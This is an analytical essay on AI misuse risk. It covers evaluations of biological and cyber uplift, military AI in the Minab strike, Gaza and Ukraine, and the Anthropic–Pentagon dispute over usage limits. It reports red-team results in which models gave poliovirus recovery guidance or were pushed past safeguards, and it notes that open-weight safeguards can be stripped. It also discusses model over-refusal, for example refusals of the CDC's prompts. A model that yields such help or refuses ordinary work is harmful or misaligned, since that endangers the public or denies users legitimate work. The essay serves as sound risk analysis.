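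*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that such doubts create a false sense of security. In conversations with three models from 2024, Brent and McKelvey obtained what they judged to be accurate guidance for recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. One of the three was Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, so its developer cannot withdraw that help. They also argue that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier, and cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make a bomb.

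Brent and McKelvey's paper is good evidence that the information is available, but weaker evidence that a novice could use it. They knew what to ask and could tell a right answer from a wrong one. Most of the novices in Massachusetts failed, even though they had newer models. The Norwegian case shows that one determined amateur can succeed at difficult chemistry, but it doesn't show how many others tried and gave up.

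Still, he is a reminder that a trial's volunteers aren't much like terrorists. Hong and colleagues paid their participants by the hour and didn't let them study the tasks at home, whereas a fanatic might work for years. But the trial also supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, which a fanatic would have to obtain without attracting attention. According to GovAI's essay, nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects.

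### Attack plans that nobody carries out

Some researchers ask people to plan an attack and have experts judge whether the plan would work. An early exercise at RAND, with models from the summer of 2023, found no significant difference between the plans of teams with and without a model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger exercise for Amazon, with 527 non-experts and a model the company hadn't yet released. The participants planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some with the model and some with only a search engine. The experts who scored the plans didn't know which participants had used the model.

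The model provided what the researchers call material uplift only for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material. It provided none in biology, where the experts estimated an average 7% chance that a model-assisted plan would get as far as releasing the agent. Amazon then changed the model and its filters, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a repeat test.

To count as material uplift, a model had to improve the plans on at least one measure by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of the scale, both when people started with the model and when they used it to revise an earlier plan. A model could miss this high bar and still help somewhat. The result is mildly reassuring about catastrophic conflict, because a radiological weapon can contaminate part of a city but could hardly kill a million people, while biology, where such a toll is most plausible,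 showed the least uplift.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more recent but much smaller test. Novices had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, using either the company's Beam model or the open-weight Kimi K3. Reflection concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift, although it says the study had few participants, one large outlier and no statistically significant result. Every participant used one of the two models, so the test couldn't show how either compares with the internet alone.

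Using Kimi K3 as the baseline is itself a problem. If each new open-weight model is considered acceptable as long as it is about as dangerous as the last, every release can look harmless while the total risk grows. If ten releases in a row each gave attackers 10% more help than the one before, the tenth would give about 2.6 times as much help as the original baseline.

### What developers say about their own models

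Developers also run tests on versions of their models that the public never sees. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

- **CB-1:** the model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.
- **CB-2:** the model can replace the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new one.

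In June 2026 Anthropic assessed Mythos 5, which it released to the public with safeguards as Fable 5. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having crossed the CB-1 threshold, though it says it is hard to be fully confident. It judges that the model falls short of CB-2 but calls this "much less clear" than for earlier models. It says that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel biological weapons and materially increase their chances of success. On 1 September Anthropic reached the same conclusions about both thresholds for Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty about CB-2.

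The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 is close to CB-2 came from an exercise on protecting crops from disease. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary plant pathogen. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three teams with one. Outside graders estimated that such work would normally take 40 to 95 working days.

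Anthropic suggests that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That may be right, but all six teams had the model, so nobody knows whether the specialists would have won without it. There were also only three teams of each kind, so even if background made no difference, teams without specialists would take the top two places one time in five.

In a separate exercise, five teams planned a biological catastrophe with the model's help, and every plan had critical gaps. The reviewers found that the model made overoptimistic plans, chose complicated designs over simpler ones that were more likely to work, and sometimes continued with a plan after identifying a flaw in it. In chemistry, the model was more useful to people who already knew more.

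Anthropic judges its less capable Sonnet 5 similarly. It thinks the model gives limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons, but is less sure how much the model might speed up people with expertise. These are a company's judgements of its own products, but it has no obvious commercial motive to admit that a model could help make biological weapons.

### Which side help for experts supports

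The best-controlled experiment found that untrained people got no large benefit from models. Arguments that private misuse is the larger danger usually feature this kind of attacker. The claim that models greatly help experts rests on small exercises and reviewers' opinions. Because experts seem to gain more than untrained people but we know less about them, GovAI's essay calls for pilot studies of how much models help experts.

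Models can help trained scientists, at least in harmless work. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 improved the efficiency of a standard laboratory procedure 79-fold. A weapons programme involves much more than one procedure, but a team with a working laboratory has an advantage over a lone novice because it can test such a suggestion straight away.

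A small relative gain for a capable team can also matter more than a large one for novices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI raises a state programme's chance of producing a new weapon from 40% to 60%, and a novice's chance from 1 in 100,000 to 4 in 100,000. The novice's chance quadruples, but AI would have to help about 6,700 novice attempts to add as many expected successes as it adds by helping one state programme.

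This seems to only partly favour the view that government use is the larger danger, because a well-resourced team could belong to a rich cult such as Aum Shinrikyo as well as to a state. A large state can hire the rare experts whom a CB-2 model would replace, so such a model might help a small state or a wealthy group more. A cult that makes a weapon also probably intends to use it, while a state may never do so.

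People with some training may also pose more danger than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a research review, suggests that users with basic university training in biology may benefit more from models because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed how much models helped with growing cells, but all their participants were close to beginners.

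If governments are the main worry here, the danger is a secret weapons programme rather than the military chatbots that feature in most arguments about government use. Contracts with the Pentagon would do little to prevent it. Anthropic thinks a sophisticated, determined state could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights, though it doesn't think states are currently making this a priority. Better protection of the weights might therefore reduce this risk more than stricter rules for customers.

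### Cyberattacks

Hacking is easier to test realistically than biology because researchers can build a whole network and let a model attack it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, uses a simulated network attack with 32 steps. This is much more demanding than a set of separate questions. If the steps were independent, a model with a 90% chance of passing each one would complete all 32 only about 3% of the time, and it would need nearly 98% per step to succeed half the time.

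Those figures assume that the attacker gets one try at each step. If the same model could retry each failed step once, its chance of finishing would rise from 3% to 72%. A program can retry a step in seconds, whereas a failed experiment with living cells can set the attacker back by days. That is another reason to expect AI to help attackers sooner in hacking than in biology, even if it is equally proficient in both subjects.

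A simulation without active defenders probably overstates how often an attack would succeed, because people defend real networks and a failed attempt may alert them to the intruder.

Models differ a great deal in how well they perform cyber tasks. Anthropic describes Sonnet 5 as significantly less capable at them than Mythos 5, which came out in the same month, and gives Sonnet 5 lighter safeguards.

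### How long a restriction protects

A provider can block dangerous requests on a hosted model, but this reduces the risk only if the block works and attackers can't get the same help elsewhere. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information from mid-2025 models despite their safeguards. Providers have since added stronger filters. For example, when somebody asks Fable 5 about advanced biology, a classifier can redirect the request to a less capable model.

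Determined users can strip the safeguards from downloaded weights, so restricting hosted models only delays private attackers until an open-weight model matches their capabilities. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, put this lag at about four months. In July, the UK AI Security Institute estimated it at four to seven months for cyber tasks.

If attackers can only use models that are $L$ months old, they pose roughly the risk that the best hosted models would have posed $L$ months earlier. When that risk doubles every $T$ months, a perfect restriction on hosted models cuts it at any given moment by

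$$1 - 2^{-L/T}$$

| How fast the risk doubles | Reduction with a four-month lag | Reduction with a seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Every 4 months | 50% | 70% |
| Every 12 months | 21% | 33% |
| Every 24 months | 11% | 18% |

Nobody knows how fast the risk is growing, but the table shows that a short lag between restricted and open-weight models gives the most protection when progress is fast. If the restricted models stopped improving, open-weight models would catch up and the restriction would no longer protect anyone.

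A four-month delay gives defenders plenty of time to fix a software flaw and send out the fix, but judging by Covid-19, it is much too short to test and manufacture a new vaccine. A temporary restriction on hosted models therefore protects better against hackers than against a new disease, unless governments have prepared before the dangerous model appears.

These lags are averages over many tasks, and open-weight models could be further behind in dangerous biology if their developers left the relevant material out of the training data. The lag could also grow if the leading open-weight developers stopped publishing their best models. Restrictions on hosted models would then protect for longer.

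## AI models in military operations

Armed forces rarely publish tests of the AI they use in war, so outsiders learn about it mostly from leaks, official inquiries and journalists. The best-documented case is the American missile strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. AI software was part of the process that led to the strike, but accounts differ on how much it contributed.

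### From sensor to strike

The software was the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir built under a $1.3 billion contract with the Pentagon. Maven is a decision-support system. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, and Military Times describe how it covers most of the work between the first sign of a target and the order to fire:

1. Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and other data in one display.
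2. It classifies possible targets.
3. It suggests which ones to strike and helps staff rank them.
4. It recommends a weapon for each, taking into account things like fuel and munitions.
5. People review the plan, and a commander decides whether to strike.

Most of this doesn't require a language model, and reports disagree about what Anthropic's Claude does within Maven. Albergotti says it scans and summarises documents. According to Military Times, it ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. The New York Times (2026), however, says it "does not directly create targets" and helps identify points of interest. The New York Times seems more reliable here because it separates Claude from Maven, while The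 Decoder repeats earlier reports that may have confused the two.

Claude could do harm in any of these roles. For example, a summary that leaves out a sentence about a school could mislead even a commander who would never let a model choose a target.

The published accuracy figures are old and don't cover language models. In Pentagon data from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather, compared with an overall 84% for human analysts. In 2021 an experimental Air Force system was right about 25% of the time, while its confidence score was 90%. But the site of the school in Minab was already in an American database, so poor image recognition probably didn't put the school on the target list.

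### The school in Minab

The strike came on the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that teachers phoned parents to collect their children when news came that Tehran was being bombed. Many children were still at the school when the missiles hit.

Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts, has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and puts the total at between 157 and 168. According to DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026), the prosecutor in Minab gave a final count of 156, including a teacher's unborn child. Early American reports ranged from at least 165 deaths, in OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026), to at least 175, in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report*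 (2026). Egypt Independent attributes the highest figure, 168 children and 14 adults, to Iranian state media, but the Associated Press says state media reported 168 deaths in total, so someone may have mistaken the total for the number of children. Airwars' figures are probably the best because they are based on victims' names.

The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and the main American targeting database still listed the site as a Guard facility. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation from September 2026, says satellite images showed finished walls and separate entrances by 2017, and painted walls and a football pitch in 2018. An American analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main database. According to The Decoder, the military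 reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates, and its replacement is years late.

NDTV also cites a report that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite images that didn't show the school. But images from 2018 already showed the football pitch, so either the images used were older than reported, or they showed the school and nobody recognised it. If nobody recognised it, newer images alone might not have helped.

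Bloomberg's sources said the Trump administration's order for an overwhelming assault left less time to finalise targets. Maven cut the time spent on target lists from hours to minutes. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds.

The military had also lost many of the people who might have caught the mistake. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection staff by about 90%, and the team at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had shrunk from ten people to one. No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site. If checking a target takes an hour, one person would need 25 working weeks to check 1,000 targets, and ten people would need two and a half. Even the old team would have struggled to check every target quickly, but it could have started with those close to civilians.

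Two other safeguards were weak. The cuts stopped one Pentagon office from updating the lists of hospitals, schools and other places that forces must not strike, although a former official there told the Associated Press that the lists were already out of date. American doctrine also provides for an optional, separate check on the intelligence behind a target, but The Decoder says it is unclear whether anyone requested it.

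Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Bloomberg's sources. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir reportedly changed the software to re-examine the intelligence behind targets and flag errors that human reviewers may have missed. The change suggests that the check those staff expected was missing or too weak, though it doesn't prove that the earlier version malfunctioned.

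In the experiments on automation bias, people accepted a machine's wrong answer, whereas in Minab, people apparently assumed that the software had run a check that it may never have run. Warning officers that the software can be wrong wouldn't necessarily correct that assumption. Officers would need to know exactly which checks it performs.

### Competing explanations

Albergotti's sources were former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign, and they blamed humans. They said in March that the compound was probably on a list of targets the United States had built up over decades, and that analysts had missed public information about the school or failed to record it. Albergotti argues that AI probably would not have made this mistake, since comparing old and new satellite images, or just searching the internet, could have revealed the school.

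Bloomberg's sources in the Pentagon inquiry named overreliance on AI among the causes, along with bad intelligence, the rush to finalise targets and the staff cuts. The two accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest, since both say that people left the database out of date and then failed to catch the error. Bloomberg adds that trust in Maven partly explains why they failed to catch it. If so, the military both relied too much on AI and used it too little, because it trusted the software to find outdated entries without making sure it looked for them.

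Bloomberg's account deserves more weight because it came six months later and drew on more than two dozen current and former officials, including some involved in the inquiry. But the sources were anonymous, and outsiders can't see how much blame the inquiry assigns to each cause. Palantir also has a reason to blame the data rather than the software, and the officials responsible for the database have the opposite incentive.

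No public evidence shows that Claude or any other AI model chose the school. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven included the site among its recommended targets for the first day, but people had recorded it as a military facility long before. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) notes that Bloomberg didn't report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision.

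In June, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which supplies Claude, said that the company had no access to information on exactly how the military had used its models. He also said he thought the military had obeyed Anthropic's principle that a human makes the final decision, but the company can't confirm this without seeing how the models were used. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) points out that his two statements are hard to reconcile.

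A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. According to Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission found that US forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. The mission also found that Iran's government had committed crimes against humanity while crushing protests, so it does not appear to have favored Iran. But "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would require, and the finding about US forces' conduct does not address how much a model contributed.

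Reuters also reports that the United States relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site. The reports based on Bloomberg's investigation describe the school as an outdated entry on a planned target list and don't mention a commander. Both accounts could be true, but if the aim was to kill the commander, planners may have rushed for a reason that had little to do with Maven.

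The Pentagon inquiry could settle some of this, but its report was still unpublished in late October. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, officials planned to withhold it until after the elections, although the investigation had been nearly complete for months. Members of Congress have proposed rules to force its release.

### The same mistake without AI

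Outdated records have caused disasters before. In May 1999, in a strike that did not involve AI, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had picked the building by mistake, and military databases still listed the embassy at its old address. An intelligence officer's doubts about the target didn't stop the strike.

It is therefore quite possible that US forces would have hit the school in Minab even without Maven. The entry was already wrong, and sites linked to the Guard's naval forces were high on the list of targets. AI could still have contributed by allowing staff to prepare so many targets so quickly and by making people think that a machine had checked them. But a government that wanted a fast campaign could have hurried its staff without AI. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit planned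 targets isn't the same as responding to an attack, which leaves no time to plan.

The case provides little evidence about unrestricted models. Amodei said that the military's use of Claude had not violated Anthropic's policies, so those policies would not have prevented the strike. A model that refused more requests probably wouldn't have helped either, because nothing suggests that anyone asked Claude to do something it should have refused. A mandatory check of each target against recent images would have been more useful, whatever the supplier's rules.

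### Venezuela and Gaza

The US military reportedly also used Claude in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. It isn't clear from public reports what the model did. Albergotti says military AI is currently designed mostly to find unknown or moving targets, such as Maduro, and less to check fixed ones. The case is evidence that the military was using a frontier model in real operations, but not that the model made this one more violent or more likely to succeed.

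Israel's use of AI in Gaza has drawn more criticism, but its best-known systems aren't language models. One of them, Gospel, recommends buildings to strike. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that the military's target-finding system had produced 100 targets a day during an earlier war in Gaza, where people had previously found about 50 a year.

The Israeli military's Lavender system scores people by how likely they are to be militants. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that it had marked as many as 37,000 people, that intelligence officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each before approving a strike, and that the military knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. If that rate applied to everyone on the list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The Israeli military said Lavender was a database for cross-checking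 intelligence, not a list of confirmed targets.

An officer who spent 20 seconds on each name could review 180 an hour. Twenty seconds is probably long enough to confirm that a target is a man, which the reports say was often the main check, but not to find out whether he is a militant. A human approved each strike, but we can infer little from that about how many of the machine's errors people caught.

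Gaza's health ministry has counted more than 70,000 deaths in the war, far more than in Minab but well below a million. Nobody knows how many of those people would have survived if Israel had chosen its targets without AI. Humans decided to permit killing many civilians along with one militant, and that decision could have raised the toll whatever the software recommended.

Israeli forces may also have used a system closer to a frontier model. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites five people who said both the Israeli and US militaries were using Maven in the Iran war.

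### Ukraine, China and Russia

Ukraine's best-documented uses of AI involve small, specialised models that help drones find or follow targets. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. His company and the other Ukrainian drone makers interviewed by the outlet said that a human operator always makes the final decision to strike. Drone makers have an interest in saying so, but they also have a practical reason to keep an operator, because the software misses many targets.

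The clearest example of military work with an open-weight model comes from China. In 2024, a team that included researchers from the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research institute, described ChatBIT, a tool they built by training an early version of Meta's Llama on military dialogue. It was meant to help with intelligence work and answer questions for operational decisions. Their paper doesn't show that any unit used the tool in the field.

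Researchers at Xi'an Technological University later claimed that a system based on DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model, had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. They said human planners would need 48 hours. These figures don't measure the quality of the assessments.

Russian military hackers have apparently used an open-weight model too. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware that prompted Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to write commands for the infected computer to run. The team linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments say is part of Russian military intelligence. The hackers reached the model through a public online service, so the service's operator could in principle have cut them off.

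### More targets, fewer checks

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the system, warned at a workshop that making more decisions doesn't mean making the right ones. "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?" he asked. If $V$ is the number of targets, $e$ is the share that are wrong before review, and $r$ is the share of those errors that review catches, the expected number of wrong strikes is

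$$W = V \times e \times (1-r)$$

The table uses invented numbers and assumes that 1% of entries are wrong before review.

| Campaign | Targets | Errors caught | Wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 200 | 90% | 0.2 |
| Fast, with equally good review | 1,000 | 90% | 1 |
| Fast, with hurried review | 1,000 | 50% | 5 |
| Fast, with hurried review and software that finds stale entries | 1,000 | 90% | 1 |

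The third row has 25 times as many wrong strikes as the first because there are five times as many targets and the share of errors missed is five times as large. In the last row, the software finds 80% of the errors and hurried reviewers catch half of the rest. The software makes up for the weaker review but not for the larger number of targets. To have as few wrong strikes as the slow campaign, the fast one would have to catch 98% of its errors.

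A fast bombing campaign may involve fewer mistakes than a slow one if it ends sooner. For example, a military that strikes 1,000 targets in a day and then stops may make fewer mistakes than one that strikes 200 a day for a month. But US forces kept bombing Iran after the first day, hitting 5,500 targets by 11 March and reportedly 13,000 by 6 April. AI may have made it easier to keep finding targets, but none of the published reports estimates how many the United States would have hit without it.

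Faster targeting could also save soldiers' lives or let a military destroy a missile before an enemy fires it at a city. These benefits are larger when a target is about to move or attack. If the target is a building that has stood in the same place for years, there is usually time to check it again before striking.

### What outsiders can't see

AI didn't turn any of these cases into a catastrophic conflict, but they aren't a strong test of that danger. The war with Iran had already begun when the missiles hit Minab, and Iran has no nuclear weapons. The strike still became a political symbol, and the Iranian team negotiating for a pause in the fighting called itself "Minab 168". The Belgrade bombing was a closer test because China had nuclear weapons. It led to angry protests and a diplomatic crisis, but the United States and China didn't fight. One such episode can't show how leaders would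 react to a similar mistake if they already expected an attack.

Secrecy also leaves the public record incomplete on both the harm AI causes and the harm it prevents. Minab became known because many children died at a school that outsiders could find in satellite images. A wrong strike that killed one family in a remote house might never make the news. If software flagged a school on a target list and an officer removed it, there would be no strike to report. If AI caused five wrong strikes and prevented twenty, journalists might find some of the five but would almost certainly miss the twenty.

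Even governments that investigate their own mistakes don't always publish the results. After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon took responsibility in less than a month, but it still hadn't taken responsibility for Minab after nearly eight months.

An independent audit could provide some of the missing evidence. Auditors with security clearances could randomly select 500 of the 13,000 targets in Iran and check what each site was on the day US forces struck it. If all 500 were genuine military targets, the auditors could be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.6% of the whole list were mistakes, which could still mean as many as 78. They could also check targets that Maven had rejected to see how many errors it prevented. Auditing an earlier campaign in the same way would help show whether mistakes had become more common since the military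 adopted AI, although differences between the wars would make the comparison imperfect.

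## The limits on what governments and private users may do with models

The legal fight between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, provides the best public evidence on whether armed forces have unrestricted models, as people who fear government use often assume. Court records from the case describe a military model with few restrictions, some of which depended on the customer keeping its promises.

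### What the military's version of Claude allowed

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude by training it to follow human values, monitoring its use in real time and requiring customers to accept a usage policy. Since March 2025, the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, which has looser protections.

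A monitoring tool on Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but it can't block anything and Anthropic can't read the scores. Once the military has deployed the model, Anthropic also can't see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. As of January 2026, the Pentagon's usage policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these prohibitions.

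Claude Gov's supplier couldn't see what the user did, so the model was close to unrestricted in that sense. It was still partly restricted in two others, because it refused some requests and came with rules. Those rules relied on the user's promise to follow them, but they could matter if a military lawyer cited them when objecting to an order.

### The two limits Anthropic kept

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its new AI platform for staff, and told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and allow "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. His memo also called for models "free from usage policy constraints", according to *When the Court Said Orwellian*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum.

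Under this standard, the Constitution, acts of Congress and the laws of war still apply, but the supplier adds no restrictions of its own. The government's own lawyers usually decide first what the law allows, and courts may never review a classified use.

Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons, for different reasons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, an objection that better models might remove. He also argued that AI enables surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully collect scattered records on millions of people but lack the staff to read them, while a model could read them all.

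Neither limit covers the government uses that people most fear could lead to catastrophe. If the Pentagon had accepted both limits, Claude could still have advised a president to escalate or suggested targets for a person to approve.

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's first argument is democratic, since Americans elect the president and Congress but nobody elected Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". In a post that appears in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department. A company that makes fighter jets doesn't choose the wars they are used in. If every AI supplier set its own limits, the same operation might be allowed on one system and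 forbidden on another.

The second argument is that a refusal at the wrong moment could kill people. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* reports the Pentagon's claim that limited access endangers service members. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December 2025 to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a limit. An officer facing incoming missiles may not have time to call. A government lawyer also told the California court that Anthropic might secretly manipulate its software if the company disliked an operation.

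Thayer (2026) is more moderate in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to the uncertainty when a supplier of critical technology reserves control over lawful uses. The Pentagon also denies wanting to do what Anthropic fears. WFMD reports that its spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the department didn't want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement.

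The democratic argument is strong against a company that tries to approve individual operations, but much weaker against one that declines to sell its product for a stated purpose. Anthropic says it never wanted to approve operations. According to *Anthropic vs DoW 6*, its head of policy testified that the company had offered a clause disclaiming any right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions. Amodei also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

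A model's training could cause it to refuse a request in battle, so the fear of a refusal is reasonable. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The usage policy wouldn't cause a refusal, because Anthropic can't enforce it on a deployed model.

A military would want fewer refusals from a model because most of them could be mistakes. If one in every 10,000 requests is an order that the model ought to refuse, and it refuses 90% of such orders but also 1% of legitimate requests, it would make about 100 mistaken refusals for every 0.9 correct ones. Most of the mistakes would only waste an analyst's time, but a few could come during an attack. However, a correct refusal might prevent a massacre, so the ratio alone can't determine how often a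 military model should refuse.

### The blacklisting and the two rulings

On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" of its models. He said that if it didn't, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats treated the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

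Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Both allowed a transition of up to six months. On 3 March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

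Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. The Pentagon's reasons came from a four-page memo by Michael, which warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. The government offered no evidence that Anthropic had the technical means to do this and later backed away from the claim. Lin also said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

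On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, apparently because she didn't think Anthropic fitted the law's definition of a supply-chain risk.

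### Why the courts disagreed

The two laws define the risk differently, which is part of the answer. The law in the California case concerns an "adversary" who may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Lin found that Anthropic didn't fit that description. The law in the D.C. case refers to "any person" and includes a risk that someone may "otherwise manipulate" a product. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes the majority as reading "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, a supplier that openly restricts its product can be a risk even without a hostile motive.

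The wording can't fully explain the rulings, because both courts also considered whether the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Lin relied on the insults in the public announcements and the memo's complaints about the company's behaviour in the press. The D.C. majority rejected the retaliation claim. It also considered the failure to consult Anthropic beforehand harmless, reasoning that consulting the company would not have changed Hegseth's decision.

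The judges probably also differed in how willing they were to question a defence secretary during a war. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed financial harm to one company against "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active conflict. Lin agreed that the government deserves deference on national security, but said invoking national security was "not a blank check". She was also judging broader penalties, including Hegseth's ban on any business between Anthropic and military contractors.

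Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear its case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government urged the full court on 18 November to refuse. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the full court will rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for that prediction.

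The designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld remains in force for now. National Law Review warns that the government could use the same law against other American suppliers whose restrictions it opposes. If the ruling stands, a company that wanted to forbid the use of its model in nuclear planning, for example, would have to consider the risk of being blacklisted too. Anthropic says its blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

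The two sides still describe the restrictions differently. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael as saying on 20 November that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. According to the California record, Anthropic had agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. Michael may have been describing the company's earlier or standard terms.

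### What OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to

Anthropic's competitors reached agreements soon after its talks failed. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract records that the outlet obtained by suing the government. In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a contract worth up to $200 million to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". The companies also promised to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy and to forecast the risks of their own products.

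An amendment to OpenAI's contract, dated 27 February 2026, lets the company's engineers work inside military commands. The government blacked out the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section. The records for Google and xAI contain no such section, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because The Intercept was still waiting for documents on those two companies' work on classified networks.

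Two of the documents suggest that the Pentagon asked OpenAI to make its model refuse as little as possible. The Pentagon and OpenAI say these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract has no such provision. The drafts are decent evidence that somebody considered asking for a model that refuses less, but they don't show that OpenAI supplied one. OpenAI could also have supplied one without a clause requiring it.

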